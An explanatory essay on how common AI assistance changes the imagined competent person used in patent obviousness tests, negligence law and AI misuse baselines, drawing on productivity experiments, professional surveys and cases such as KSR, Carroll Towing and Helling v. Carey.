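# How widespread AI assistance changes standards of ordinary skill, reasonable care and dangerous capability

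## Standards that compare conduct or risk with a competent person

Many rules in law, professional discipline and safety policy judge an act by comparing it with what an imagined competent person would or could have done. Patent examiners ask whether an invention would have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Judges in negligence cases ask how much care a reasonable person would have taken. Companies that build AI models ask how much a model could help someone with only basic technical training to cause serious harm. This imagined person, called the reference person, always has some set of tools, even if no one has written them down. Once AI assistants that can research, write, program and analyse become ordinary tools, the reference person can do more, and the comparison can come out differently even if the rule's wording stays the same.

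In one experiment with an office task, less-educated people who had access to AI scored higher on average than better-educated people who did not. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,174 adults in Argentina were asked in late 2025 to answer an email from a fictional boss. The email included a report with text, a figure and a table, and a good reply had to diagnose a business problem and propose a remedy. A randomly chosen 562 participants could use a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while the others worked alone. The researchers scored the replies in standard deviations, a unit of how widely scores spread, and set the average for less-educated participants without AI at zero. On that scale, better-educated participants without AI averaged 0.548, and less-educated participants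 with AI averaged 1.242.

A reply written without AI that scores 0.548 is better than a less-educated colleague's average reply in an office where nobody has an AI assistant, but about 0.7 SD below what that colleague typically sends in an office where everybody has one. A manager who expects competent work would accept the reply in the first office but might well send it back in the second.

### The five parts of a standard

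Any standard of this kind has five parts, though the people who write the rule often leave some of them unstated:

- The reference person, who may be a specialist of middling ability, a prudent layperson, a typical member of a profession or a novice. In AI misuse policies a novice is someone with a basic technical background and no specialist training.
- The task, such as designing a compound, reading a scan or writing a brief. An assistant may help a great deal with one and hardly at all with another.
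- The tools the person has, including some knowledge of how to use them and where they fail.
- The date at which those tools count. A court looking back at an operation performed in 2023 would normally consider what surgeons had in 2023.
- The margin, or how large a difference from the reference person matters. An inventor has to go beyond what the reference person would have found obvious, whereas a driver is negligent merely by falling short of reasonable care.

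In the office example only the tools changed. The reader of the email, the problem and the reply were the same.

A standard can also require knowledge of a tool's faults. In July 2026 a federal court in Tacoma, Washington, considered the case of a lawyer whose filings contained dozens of inaccurate citations, apparently invented by a generative AI tool. The court did not accept ignorance of how the technology works as an excuse, according to *Federal Court* (2026), a post on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog. Lawson argues in *Professionalism as guardrails for GenAI research*, a column in the Michigan Bar Journal, that by now all lawyers should know that uncritical reliance on AI research falls below professional standards. The competent lawyer used for comparison therefore knows that AI assistants invent cases, whether or not she uses one. A lawyer who pleaded ignorance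 in the first months of ChatGPT would have had a better argument.

### Aided and unaided skill

Aided skill is what a person can do with the AI tools in ordinary use, and unaided skill is what the same person can do without them. Aided skill can improve even if unaided skill does not.

In the second stage of the Argentine experiment, straight after sending the email, all participants answered questions about the business problem without an assistant. Less-educated participants who had had access to AI did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.171 SD, but they again trailed their better-educated peers, by 0.200 SD. How participants had worked seems to have mattered more. Among heavy users of the assistant, those who spent little time on the task wrote replies as good as those who spent longer. Without the assistant, however, the quick workers scored only 0.065 SD above people who had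 taken little help and spent little time, while the slower ones scored 0.732 SD above them. Participants chose how to work, so part of that difference may reflect existing differences between them.

Other trials have found conflicting effects on unaided skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. A GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions produced no detectable loss. Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 SD. Fan concludes that nobody can yet make a claim about whole populations in either direction. The studies that measure unaided skill are small, and the very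 large usage datasets don't measure it.

The difference between aided and unaided skill matters for a standard of care when the tools are unavailable. If a network outage leaves a doctor without AI, a court that has come to expect aided skill may expect more than she can deliver. Physicians worry about this loss of skill more for trainees than for themselves. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, while 28% had the same concern about themselves.

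### Baselines, uplift and marginal risk

A baseline is the set of tools and knowledge that people have without the AI model under test. Evaluators using a dated baseline, which some authors call a pre-AI baseline, compare what people can do with the new model to what people could do with the tools of a past year, such as the search engines and textbooks of 2021. A moving baseline, which some authors call a post-AI baseline, includes whatever is available today, including other AI models. Patent law mixes the two, because the filing date fixes the tools for any one application, but an application filed a year later is judged against a better-equipped reference person.

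Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated set of other tools. Without the second half of that definition the number means very little. Cruces and colleagues told their control group, the participants who worked without the assistant, not to consult outside sources or ask anyone for help. The gain of 1.242 SD for less-educated people is therefore uplift over working with no AI and no search engine either. Yet 68% of the less-educated participants and 77% of the better-educated ones had used AI before, and at home most of them could simply have opened a chatbot. Against a moving baseline that let them do so, the uplift from this particular assistant would have been much smaller, perhaps close to nothing. (Some did so anyway. The researchers estimate that 13% of the control group broke the rule and used AI, which pulls the measured gain down a little.)

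A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it, such as tighter security around the model or stricter refusal of certain requests. Developers who set such thresholds often think in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, rather than the total risk people face with the model in the world. The choice of baseline can decide whether a model is judged to need stronger safeguards. If ten models are released one after another, each slightly more helpful to a would-be attacker than the last, none adds much risk against a baseline that moves with each release, but the tenth might add a great deal against a baseline fixed in 2021.

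### Why the direction of change depends on the purpose

If AI assistance raises ordinary skill, whether a rule becomes stricter or looser depends on its purpose. Patents reward inventors for going beyond the ordinary, so they become harder to get when ordinary practitioners can do more. Negligence law protects people from carelessness. If a reasonable person would have run a quick check with an AI tool, skipping it starts to look careless, and the duty of care becomes more demanding. In misuse policy, the competent person is the threat, and more skill makes an attacker more dangerous.

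Misuse is the most awkward of these cases because total risk and marginal risk can move in opposite directions. If every novice already has a capable assistant, novices are more dangerous than they were in 2021, but one more model of similar ability adds hardly anything to what they can do. A developer who looked only at marginal risk could relax its safeguards when the higher total risk gives everyone more reason to want them.

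None of this follows automatically just because a good tool exists. A court may find that the AI check was unreliable or too costly, and an examiner still has to decide whether ordinary practitioners had the assistant on the relevant date. That is partly a question of fact about how many people in a field use such tools and for what.

### How many professionals use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its headline figure of 81% covers "any awareness or use" of AI, and includes 9% who were unsure which AI applications their practice offers. The survey found that 72% have worked at least one application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The most common use, at 39%, is summarising medical research and standards of care. Only 17% use AI to assist with diagnosis. That is the relevant figure in a dispute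 over a missed diagnosis, and it is far from showing a general custom.

Lawyers report similar overall levels of use. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 700 lawyers, 83% of whom use AI at work. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of attorneys in law firms use AI weekly, and that the share who use it three or more times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47%. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) shows the speed of the change most clearly. It reports on a survey of 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am, in which nearly seven in ten used generative AI for work in autumn 2025, while most law firms still had no formal AI policy or training programme.

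Programmers have the longest run of figures, from Stack Overflow's annual survey. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the share using AI tools as 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) puts it at 83% for 2026. The rise from 2025 to 2026 may not mean much, because respondents volunteer instead of forming a random sample and Stack Overflow changed the wording of the question in 2026, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. Frequency of use is probably more informative. Of those with coding assistants or agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work themselves), 73% use them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). But only 20% use AI to deploy, operate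 or troubleshoot live systems. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% trust the output when they can easily verify it and 6.6% trust it for many tasks including important decisions, so on these numbers a careful programmer in 2026 uses AI and checks its output.

Researchers are somewhat behind in using AI. In a worldwide survey by the publisher Springer Nature in March 2026, nearly half of 10,480 responses reported frequent AI use for gathering information and editing (*Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows*, 2026). The figure was about 48% for people with under three years' experience and 34% for those with twenty years or more. Fewer used AI to review papers. The share is higher when any use of AI tools for work is counted. Elsevier's *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* puts it at 58% of researchers in 2025, up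 from 37% a year earlier. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey from April, 28% of academic researchers used AI agents daily, compared with 40% of developers.

All of these figures are self-reported, and several come from companies that sell to the people they surveyed. "Use" covers anything from an experiment last spring to four hours a day. The figures are good enough to show that having an AI assistant is now ordinary in all four occupations. They are much weaker evidence that using one is ordinary for a particular task, which is what a judge or an examiner usually needs to know.

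### Whether AI helps weaker performers more

Reference persons differ in ability, so it also matters whether AI improves performance more at the bottom of the range or at the top. In the Argentine experiment, less-educated participants gained more (1.242 SD) than better-educated ones (0.834 SD), which shrank the gap between them by about three-quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139 SD. Part of the reason is that 64% of those who used the assistant pasted a complete piece of its text into their answer. Even with access to AI, however, only about 13% of less-educated and 21% of better-educated participants reached the top band of scores.

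There are reasons not to rely on these exact numbers. The task took people about ten minutes on average and included all the information needed to solve it, which is rarely true of a lawsuit or laboratory work. About a third of eligible people never finished. GPT-4.1 is also much weaker than the models people use at the end of 2026, and it is hard to say whether stronger models would close the remaining gap or open a new one.

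In most of the workplace trials that Cruces and colleagues summarise, AI helped less-skilled workers more than skilled ones. In a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI improved performance by about 43% among the initially weaker half and 17% among the stronger half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Issues resolved per hour rose by 15% on average, by 30 to 34% among novice or less-skilled agents, and only slightly among the most experienced.

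Other studies found that AI helped more-skilled people most. Daniotti and colleagues, using data on more than 160,000 software developers, found the gains concentrated among experienced developers, with little sign of benefit to beginners. When Otis and colleagues offered AI business advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs, the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) suggests that less-skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, and that more-skilled people gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended, which would reconcile the two groups of findings. This seems plausible, since answering a support query is a much better-defined job than running a business. It would mean that the trials showing the greatest levelling are poor guides to invention or to a long attack, where much of the difficulty is in working out what to do next.

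The benefit of AI assistance may also depend more on skill at using it than on prior ability. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 students at Texas A&M University teach themselves about language models for three days, some with ChatGPT and some with any resource except such models, before an exam to which they could bring one page of notes. The ChatGPT group did better on average. Skill at prompting the model and checking its answers predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Students with little of that skill gained little or even did worse. The sample is small, and the exam measured what the students had learned more than what they could do while using the tool. But if the result holds up, a standard that takes "an ordinary practitioner with an AI assistant" as its reference person must also specify how well that practitioner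 uses the assistant.

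## Patent law: what a person of ordinary skill would find obvious

Patent law describes its reference person in more detail than most fields do. In the United States, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art" (the skilled person). The "art" is the technical field, and the "prior art" is whatever was already public, such as earlier patents, articles and products on sale. If any competent practitioner would have taken the same step, the public gets little in return for granting a monopoly on it. Widespread use of AI by ordinary practitioners should therefore make patents generally harder to get, though it could make them easier to get in some circumstances.

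### How a US court tests for obviousness

The framework comes from *Graham v. John Deere Co.*, a Supreme Court decision of 1966. The US Patent and Trademark Office summarises it in a notice that asked the public how AI should affect the test, the USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A court or examiner has to establish four things:

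1. What the prior art contains.
2. How the claimed invention differs from it.
3. What level of skill is ordinary in the field.
4. Whether there is objective evidence that the invention was not obvious, such as commercial success, a need that others had long failed to meet, or unexpected results.

To determine the level of ordinary skill in a field, the Federal Circuit (the appeals court for patent cases) considers the problems that arise there, previous solutions to them, the pace of innovation, the sophistication of the technology, and the education of people working in the field. Tools are not on that list, but judges take them into account anyway. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026), a study of patents on drugs discovered with AI, gives the example of *In re Kubin*, a 2009 case about isolating a gene. The Federal Circuit found that cloning and sequencing techniques had become so well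 known and reliable that a skilled person could have expected to succeed, though the result had once been unpredictable.

Courts presume that the skilled person has only ordinary ability but knows all the prior art in the field, which no real practitioner does. In drug cases, the "person" is often a team. One court, in a dispute over a multiple sclerosis treatment, imagined a research group with a neurology specialist and a pharmacologist.

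In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered how inventive such a person can be. The patent covered an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed pivot. Adjustable pedals with fixed pivots and pedal sensors already existed, and an earlier patent explained that the sensor should go on a part that doesn't move, to stop its wires from chafing. The Federal Circuit had set aside a ruling that the patent was obvious, because none of the earlier documents addressed the precise problem the inventor was trying to solve. The Supreme Court rejected this approach as too rigid. It said that when a problem needs solving and there are "a finite number of identified, predictable solutions", a skilled person has good reason to try them, and success is probably the product of ordinary skill.

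The Court also described the skilled person as having ordinary creativity and not being an automaton. Ni points out that nobody has established the upper limit of that creativity. This was already a problem before AI, but it becomes larger when a small creative step, such as retraining a public model on slightly different data, can greatly change the results.

Under the current statute, the skilled person has the knowledge and tools available before the application's effective filing date. (The older version, which applied in KSR, used the date of the invention.) Suppose two companies file applications for similar inventions, one in March 2021 and the other in March 2026. The later invention must be non-obvious to a skilled person who has five more years of published work and, in many fields, a capable AI assistant. If both patents are litigated in 2030, the judge must still assess the earlier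 one against the skilled person of 2021. New tools can therefore raise the standard for new applications without changing it for old ones, whereas a dated baseline in an AI company's misuse framework stays the same for every later model.

### One drug candidate, with and without AI screening

A hypothetical example shows how much obviousness can depend on the tools available. Suppose a published article describes a family of molecules that block an enzyme involved in inflammation. The molecules share a core with four positions, and a chemist could attach any of 30 familiar chemical groups at each, which makes 30⁴, or 810,000, possible molecules. The article gives results for 40 of them. A company makes another member of the family, finds it is fifty times as potent as the best of the 40, and applies for a patent.

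Suppose first that skilled chemists at the filing date have only older design software. Ni describes such software as following fixed, hand-coded procedures whose results researchers must laboriously verify. It cannot reliably rank a large library of molecules. An ordinary team that can make and test 300 compounds a year would need 2,700 years to test the whole family, and nothing in the article points to the company's molecule. The company should get its patent because the options, though finite, are not identified or predictable in any useful sense, and because the fifty-fold gain is an unexpected result.

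Suppose the company files a few years later, when a public AI screening model is standard equipment in the field. The article and the molecule are the same, so the prior art and the molecule's difference from it have not changed. But an ordinary team can now screen all 810,000 candidates with the model in a weekend and then make the top 100. From experience, the team expects about ten of those to be far more potent than anything in the article. The company's molecule ranks 37th. The application would probably fail, because a court could well find that the skilled person had a short list of options, a reason to try them and a reasonable expectation of success. The molecule's high potency would also no longer be much of a surprise, since the model predicted it.

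The company could still argue that expecting something in the top 100 to work is not quite the same as expecting number 37 to work. Tull and Miller, two patent attorneys whom Ni quotes, think AI could make inventions obvious even where the number of possible solutions is "beyond that of human calculation", but no court has had to decide how long a machine-made shortlist can be before its entries stop being obvious. The company might also show that the molecule has a valuable property the model did not predict, or that nobody had known the enzyme was worth blocking. Ni recommends both strategies under existing law, but warns that they work only until AI can predict those things too.

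The result reverses if the public model instead ranks the molecule 40,000th and the company found it with a private model trained on thousands of its own unpublished experiments. Confidential data are not prior art, so the skilled person cannot have them. The molecule therefore looks surprising to that person, even though finding it was routine for the company. According to Ni, large drug companies' private datasets are usually bigger than any consistent public dataset for the same task. If so, AI could make patents easier to get for the companies with the most data, because their abilities have improved more than the skilled person's. I would not assume this effect is small, at least in pharmaceuticals.

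### Why a shorter disclosure might be enough

Patent law also uses the skilled person to decide how much an applicant must disclose. In return for the monopoly, the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it without undue experimentation, a requirement called enablement. A skilled person with better tools needs less instruction. Suppose the company in the example claimed every member of the family above a certain potency but described only ten of them. A rival with older software would need years to find the rest, while a rival with the screening model could start right away with a ranked list. Shuang Liu, whose work Ni cites, argues that AI tools can help applicants meet the enablement requirement for such broad claims.

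In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a patent applicant who claims a whole class of inventions must enable others to make and use the whole class. Amgen had claimed all antibodies that bind to certain spots on a protein called PCSK9 and so help the body clear cholesterol. It gave the sequences of 26 such antibodies and a procedure for finding more, which amounted to generating candidates and testing them. An applicant may leave others a reasonable amount of experimentation, but the Court found that Amgen had left them to trial and error.

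An AI model that produces a list of candidates, nine in ten of which fail in the laboratory, looks a lot like Amgen's procedure with a faster first step. A model that could reliably predict which members of the class work would better support enablement. AI will probably affect obviousness and enablement differently, because a broad claim fails for obviousness if the skilled person would have arrived at even one molecule within it, whereas enablement must extend to the claim's full scope. A moderately good screening model could therefore make a broad claim obvious without coming close to enabling it.

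An applicant who defends a thin disclosure by arguing that a skilled person could fill the gaps with ordinary AI tools also concedes that the skilled person had those tools. An opponent will use that concession to argue that the invention was obvious.

Ni worries about a different tactic, in which a company uses AI to find close chemical variants of a drug it has already patented and then claims them in a "continuation", a follow-up application that keeps the original filing date. The filing-date rule offers some protection, because the original description must have enabled a skilled person to make and use those variants with the tools available on that date.

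### What courts and patent offices have decided

No ruling of 2025 or 2026 described in the literature above settles whether the skilled person uses AI to solve problems.

The closest case is the Federal Circuit's *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2025). AliveCor held patents on a smartwatch that monitors the pulse with a light sensor and, when it detects an irregularity, prompts the wearer to record an electrocardiogram. Some claims added the use of machine learning to detect the irregularity, without specifying an algorithm. Apple pointed to an earlier wrist device with both sensors and to two papers, from 1997 and 2012, that applied machine learning to heart signals. The court agreed with the patent office's appeal board that the combination was obvious, even though neither paper described exactly this use.

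Ni seems to overstate the decision in reading it as an explicit endorsement of a skilled person with access to machine learning. Machine learning was part of what AliveCor claimed, so the court had to decide whether applying it to heart data was obvious, not whether a skilled person would have used it to come up with some other invention. The court even accepted that a skilled person in this field did not need advanced expertise in machine learning. The board did rely on a kind of evidence that carries over, namely that people in the field were already interested in adapting machine learning to biomedical problems and had succeeded by the relevant date.

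At the European Patent Office (EPO), where the equivalent requirement is called inventive step, parties have offered chatbot answers as evidence. In *T 1193/23* (2025), a Board of Appeal case about spinning machines, the patent owner read out ChatGPT's answers on the difference between "checking" and "monitoring". The board called the answers irrelevant because the test is how a skilled person understands the words. It held that the growing use of chatbots did not justify assuming that their answers reflect that understanding at the relevant date, since users don't know the training data and small changes in wording can change the answer. GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO*, a law firm's summary, describes a similar ruling in T 0206/22 and a third case, T 0535/21, in which a board wanted independent confirmation of Microsoft Copilot's output about microcontrollers. All three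 decisions are about proving a fact or a meaning. They leave open whether the skilled person should be assumed to use AI tools, since a chemist can use a screening model without its output being treated as expert testimony.

Another EPO board has confirmed that using AI to develop an invention does not in itself rule out an inventive step. Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026) reports the decision, which arose from an attempt to name an AI system as the inventor. *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) quotes a judge's view that the obviousness threshold may need to change as AI becomes more widespread. But *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, by Gierse, Buchheim and two other German patent attorneys, reports that the prevailing view in autumn 2025 was that the skilled person did not yet routinely use generative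 AI.

In April 2024 the US patent office requested public comments on how AI affects the standard of ordinary skill. Its questions included whether the "person" must be human, how to establish which AI tools are in common use in a field, and how to treat a model whose training data are more recent than the filing date. The office also asked whether AI affects how much experimentation is undue. It took no position on any of these questions.

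Respondents from the drug industry mostly opposed giving the skilled person access to AI. According to Ni, Amgen argued that a person with such access has extraordinary rather than ordinary skill. The trade association PhRMA called AI drug discovery recent and highly experimental, and said that companies use it unevenly across fields. Both have an interest in a low bar for patents, though the point about uneven use is fair. Opinions varied more in earlier consultations. In 2019 many commenters agreed that AI would affect the level of ordinary skill, while some objected that machines are not persons. In 2023 some wanted the office to treat any contribution by AI as obvious, or at least to presume it obvious unless the applicant could show otherwise, while others said that the use of AI should make no difference.

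Since then the USPTO has acted on inventorship and on its own use of AI, but not visibly on obviousness. Its *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, issued in November 2025, treats AI systems as tools that human inventors use. The guidance sets no standard for inventiveness, as AIPPI's *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI assisted inventions* notes. AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property lawyers, takes the position that the skilled person should be assumed to use AI only if the average person in the field would be expected to. Since October 2025, a USPTO pilot programme has been sending applicants AI-generated search results before examination begins, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026).

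The USPTO's own language models apply the conventional standard of the skilled person (PHOSITA), who has no AI tools. Messinger reports in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* that officials confirmed this and said they were monitoring the case law. An examiner may therefore use AI to assess an invention while assuming that the skilled person had none. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because the law already presumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, and an examiner who finds more of it with AI gets closer to that presumed knowledge.

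### Proposals for changing the test

Ryan Abbott, a law professor, made the best-known case for change in his 2019 article *Everything Is Obvious*. He argues that once inventive machines become the standard means of research in a field, the skilled person should be defined as someone using such a machine, and eventually as the machine itself. As the machines improved, more inventions would count as obvious, until little was left to patent. The proposal is attractive because it bases the standard on how people actually do research. It would stop a company from patenting what any competitor could have generated with the same software.

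Hindsight is one difficulty, because a current model has been trained on text about the invention or later work that builds on it, so its answer that the invention is obvious is weak evidence. Gierse and colleagues suggest using archived models as a partial remedy. Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model such as Llama 2, released in 2023, and run it years later on a problem from an application filed after the model's release. But the person who writes the question already knows the answer. At the EPO, examiners formulate the technical problem by comparing the invention with the closest prior art, so the old model would be given a question that nobody could have written in that form at the time.

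The results would also vary from run to run. If an archived model produces the claimed solution in three runs out of a hundred, it is not clear whether the invention was obvious, and the parties would argue about the prompt, the settings and who should run the test. Ni mentions a proposal by Haque, Rose and DeSetto that the patent office keep its own models, indexed by month or even by day. That would settle which model to use, but the office would still have to decide how many successful runs make an invention obvious.

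Unequal access is harder to deal with. Ni reports that John Villasenor objects to a standard built on tools that only a few inventors can afford, and replies that courts have accepted expensive and laborious techniques as routine. That is a good answer for tools that are merely expensive, since a small firm can sometimes rent them or hire someone who has them, but not for tools that depend on data the owner will not share at any price. A standard based on the best private models would penalise small inventors for failing to outdo machines they could not have used, while one based on public models would favour companies with private ones.

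If promising molecules are unpatentable because AI made them easy to find, companies may also lose the incentive to pay for clinical trials. AI may lower the cost of finding a molecule without lowering the cost of testing it on patients. PhRMA puts the average cost of developing a new medicine at $2.6 billion, and only 12% of the candidates that enter clinical trials win US approval.

Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, shares Abbott's expectation but fears the outcome: a world in which AI invents everything and nothing is patentable, because a skilled person with the same AI would find it all obvious. To avoid this, he proposes distinguishing methodical experiment, which he associates with Thomas Edison, from sudden insight, which he associates with Nikola Tesla. He argues that AI can experiment methodically but cannot have flashes of insight, so inventions that come from them would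 remain patentable.

Perritt's remedy depends on a claim about the limits of AI that looks weak by the end of 2026. A system that searches enough combinations can arrive at a result that anyone would take for an insight. The remedy also fits awkwardly with the statute, which says that how an invention was made does not count against its patentability. Congress added that rule in 1952, after the Supreme Court had written of a "flash of creative genius", so that inventors who worked by patient experiment would not be disadvantaged. Perritt could reply that he cares about the result, and that a flash is only a sign that systematic search would not have found it. But the test would then depend entirely on what systematic search can find, and a court would still have to measure that.

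Ni would eventually replace non-obviousness for drugs with a standard called "inventive commercial viability". The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, would assess the technical side, and the patent office would make the final decision. This proposal addresses the worry about clinical trials more directly than Abbott or Perritt do. But as Ni explains, companies usually file for a patent before preclinical research begins, so officials would have to forecast commercial viability when nobody knows whether the molecule will be safe, let alone whether it will sell.

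Others would leave the test alone. Connor Romm, whom Ni cites, thinks it is enough to assume that the skilled person has the usual tools and the good sense to use them. Schellekens expects the bar to rise by itself as better AI becomes a normal tool. *Kubin* supports them, since the Federal Circuit raised the standard for gene cloning there without a new statute or a new kind of reference person. Ni rightly objects that this approach gives judges no reliable way to measure what a person with AI can do, but the rival proposals have the same problem, and most add others.

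For now the existing test is probably the best option, provided that the parties bring evidence about the relevant field on the filing date. General surveys of AI use aren't enough, because they don't show whether an ordinary medicinal chemist had a screening model on that date, or whether it was good enough to rank the right molecule near the top.

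## Negligence: when leaving out an AI check becomes careless

Negligence cases also depend on which tools people had on the date of the accident or mistake, but the court has to decide whether the defendant should have used them. A defendant is negligent if a reasonable person in the same position would have taken more care. The injured party (the plaintiff) must also show that the extra care would have prevented the harm. The reasonable person is careful but not perfect, and accepts some risks because avoiding every one would be too burdensome.

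### The Hand formula

The best-known account of how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the lines holding a row of six barges to a pier in New York Harbor. The row broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in one barge, the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee who looked after it had gone ashore the evening before. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

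Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand did not assign figures to them. He reasoned that wartime traffic kept the barges constantly moving and that someone was likely to be careless in the bustle, so the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

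For an AI check, P has to be the probability of a loss that the check would prevent, since the check can't reduce harm that would happen anyway. AI can lower B, the burden of checking, by doing in seconds what took a specialist an hour, and it can raise P in this sense by catching errors that people miss. It usually doesn't change L, the size of the loss, because a collapsed wall costs the same whoever checked the drawings.

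### An AI check that costs $4

Suppose a company prepares drawings for small buildings. An AI check costs $4 a drawing, and in one drawing in 2,000 it prevents a mistake that would cost the client $50,000. The expected loss it prevents (P times L) is $25 a drawing, which is more than the check costs, so the company must run it. The company has this duty because the price of checking fell. If the only way to find those mistakes were still to pay a second engineer $40 a drawing, a reasonable company could skip the check.

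The burden includes the cost of false alarms as well as the $4. Suppose each false alarm costs $300 in staff time and delay. At one false alarm in 20 drawings, these add $15 a drawing and B rises to $19, which is still less than $25. At one in 10, they add $30 and B rises to $34, so the company may leave the check out. A court that looked only at the subscription price would wrongly find the company careless in this second case. The break-even rate is 7%, or about one false alarm in 14 drawings.

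An AI check can also relax part of the standard of care by making an older precaution unnecessary. Without the AI check, the company would have to employ a second engineer who cost $20 a drawing and prevented $25 of expected loss. Once the check catches four-fifths of the mistakes that engineer would have caught, the engineer prevents only $5 of expected loss per drawing, and the company no longer has to employ one.

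Numbers like these are seldom available in real disputes. The false-alarm rate in ordinary use may not have been measured, and people disagree about how to price a lost eye or a death. Courts therefore rely heavily on custom, meaning what others in the same line of work usually do.

### When a whole trade leaves out a precaution

Custom is normally evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence. The classic authority is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Hand also wrote. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed a safe anchorage in Delaware in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day and each tug lost a barge. The government weather station at Arlington had broadcast a warning, but neither tug received it, because the only radios aboard were the masters' own broken sets.

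Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner of these tugs could say that it had done what nearly everyone else did. Hand replied that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and the only way to learn of distant bad weather. The court held the tugs liable.

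Hand found no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, and said that in such a case a court could side with those who had thought the device necessary. He therefore didn't need to condemn a universal practice, though the case is often cited as authority for doing so. AI use in many occupations in 2026 is similarly uneven. A company that skips a cheap and well-tested AI check cannot safely rely on most of its competitors skipping it too.

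But Hand also wrote that reasonable prudence is in most cases common prudence, and in *Carroll Towing* he suggested that custom might properly settle whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night. The radio was also an easier case than most AI tools, because it relayed a forecast made by meteorologists and the master decided how to respond. An AI checker makes the assessment itself, so a court has to ask how good its assessments are as well as whether the device works.

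### Helling v. Carey and its critics

The Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974) went further than *The T.J. Hooper*, because the defendants had followed a settled custom of their profession. Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists about her short sight and contact lenses since 1959. They first measured her eye pressure in 1968, when she was 32 and glaucoma had already destroyed most of her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40, of whom about one in 25,000 has the disease. The court nevertheless found the doctors negligent as a matter of law, without leaving that question to a jury. It reasoned that the test was simple, inexpensive and harmless, and that early detection would have let doctors halt the disease.

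The judges quoted Hand on custom but did not apply his formula. They said the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. If we value her loss at $1 million, P times L is $40 a patient, even if the test catches every case. Under the formula, leaving out the test would be negligent only if the test and all the follow-up it causes cost less than that.

Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, argued that the court had also misjudged the test, because raised pressure does not always mean glaucoma, normal pressure does not rule it out, and the instrument can scratch the cornea. Doctors have many other cheap tests that could occasionally find something terrible, and requiring doctors to give them all would encourage defensive medicine. He added that other courts had excused doctors for much larger risks, such as a 1% chance of an adverse drug reaction. That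 comparison seems weak, because avoiding a drug's side effects may mean going without the drug, whereas avoiding Helling's injury required only a short test.

Later evidence partly supports the critics. UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.3*, part of a law casebook, quotes the US Preventive Services Task Force, which found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults for glaucoma. The task force did find good evidence that screening detects the disease in its early stages and that early treatment helps some patients. The court had been much surer about screening younger people, in whom glaucoma is far rarer. A court could easily make the same mistake with a $4 AI check, especially when the plaintiff is the one person the check would have saved.

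Justice Utter agreed with the result in *Helling* but thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was in effect imposing something close to strict liability, which makes defendants pay even when they are not at fault. Strict liability would be a more candid basis for some claims about unused AI, but it would need a different justification from the Hand formula.

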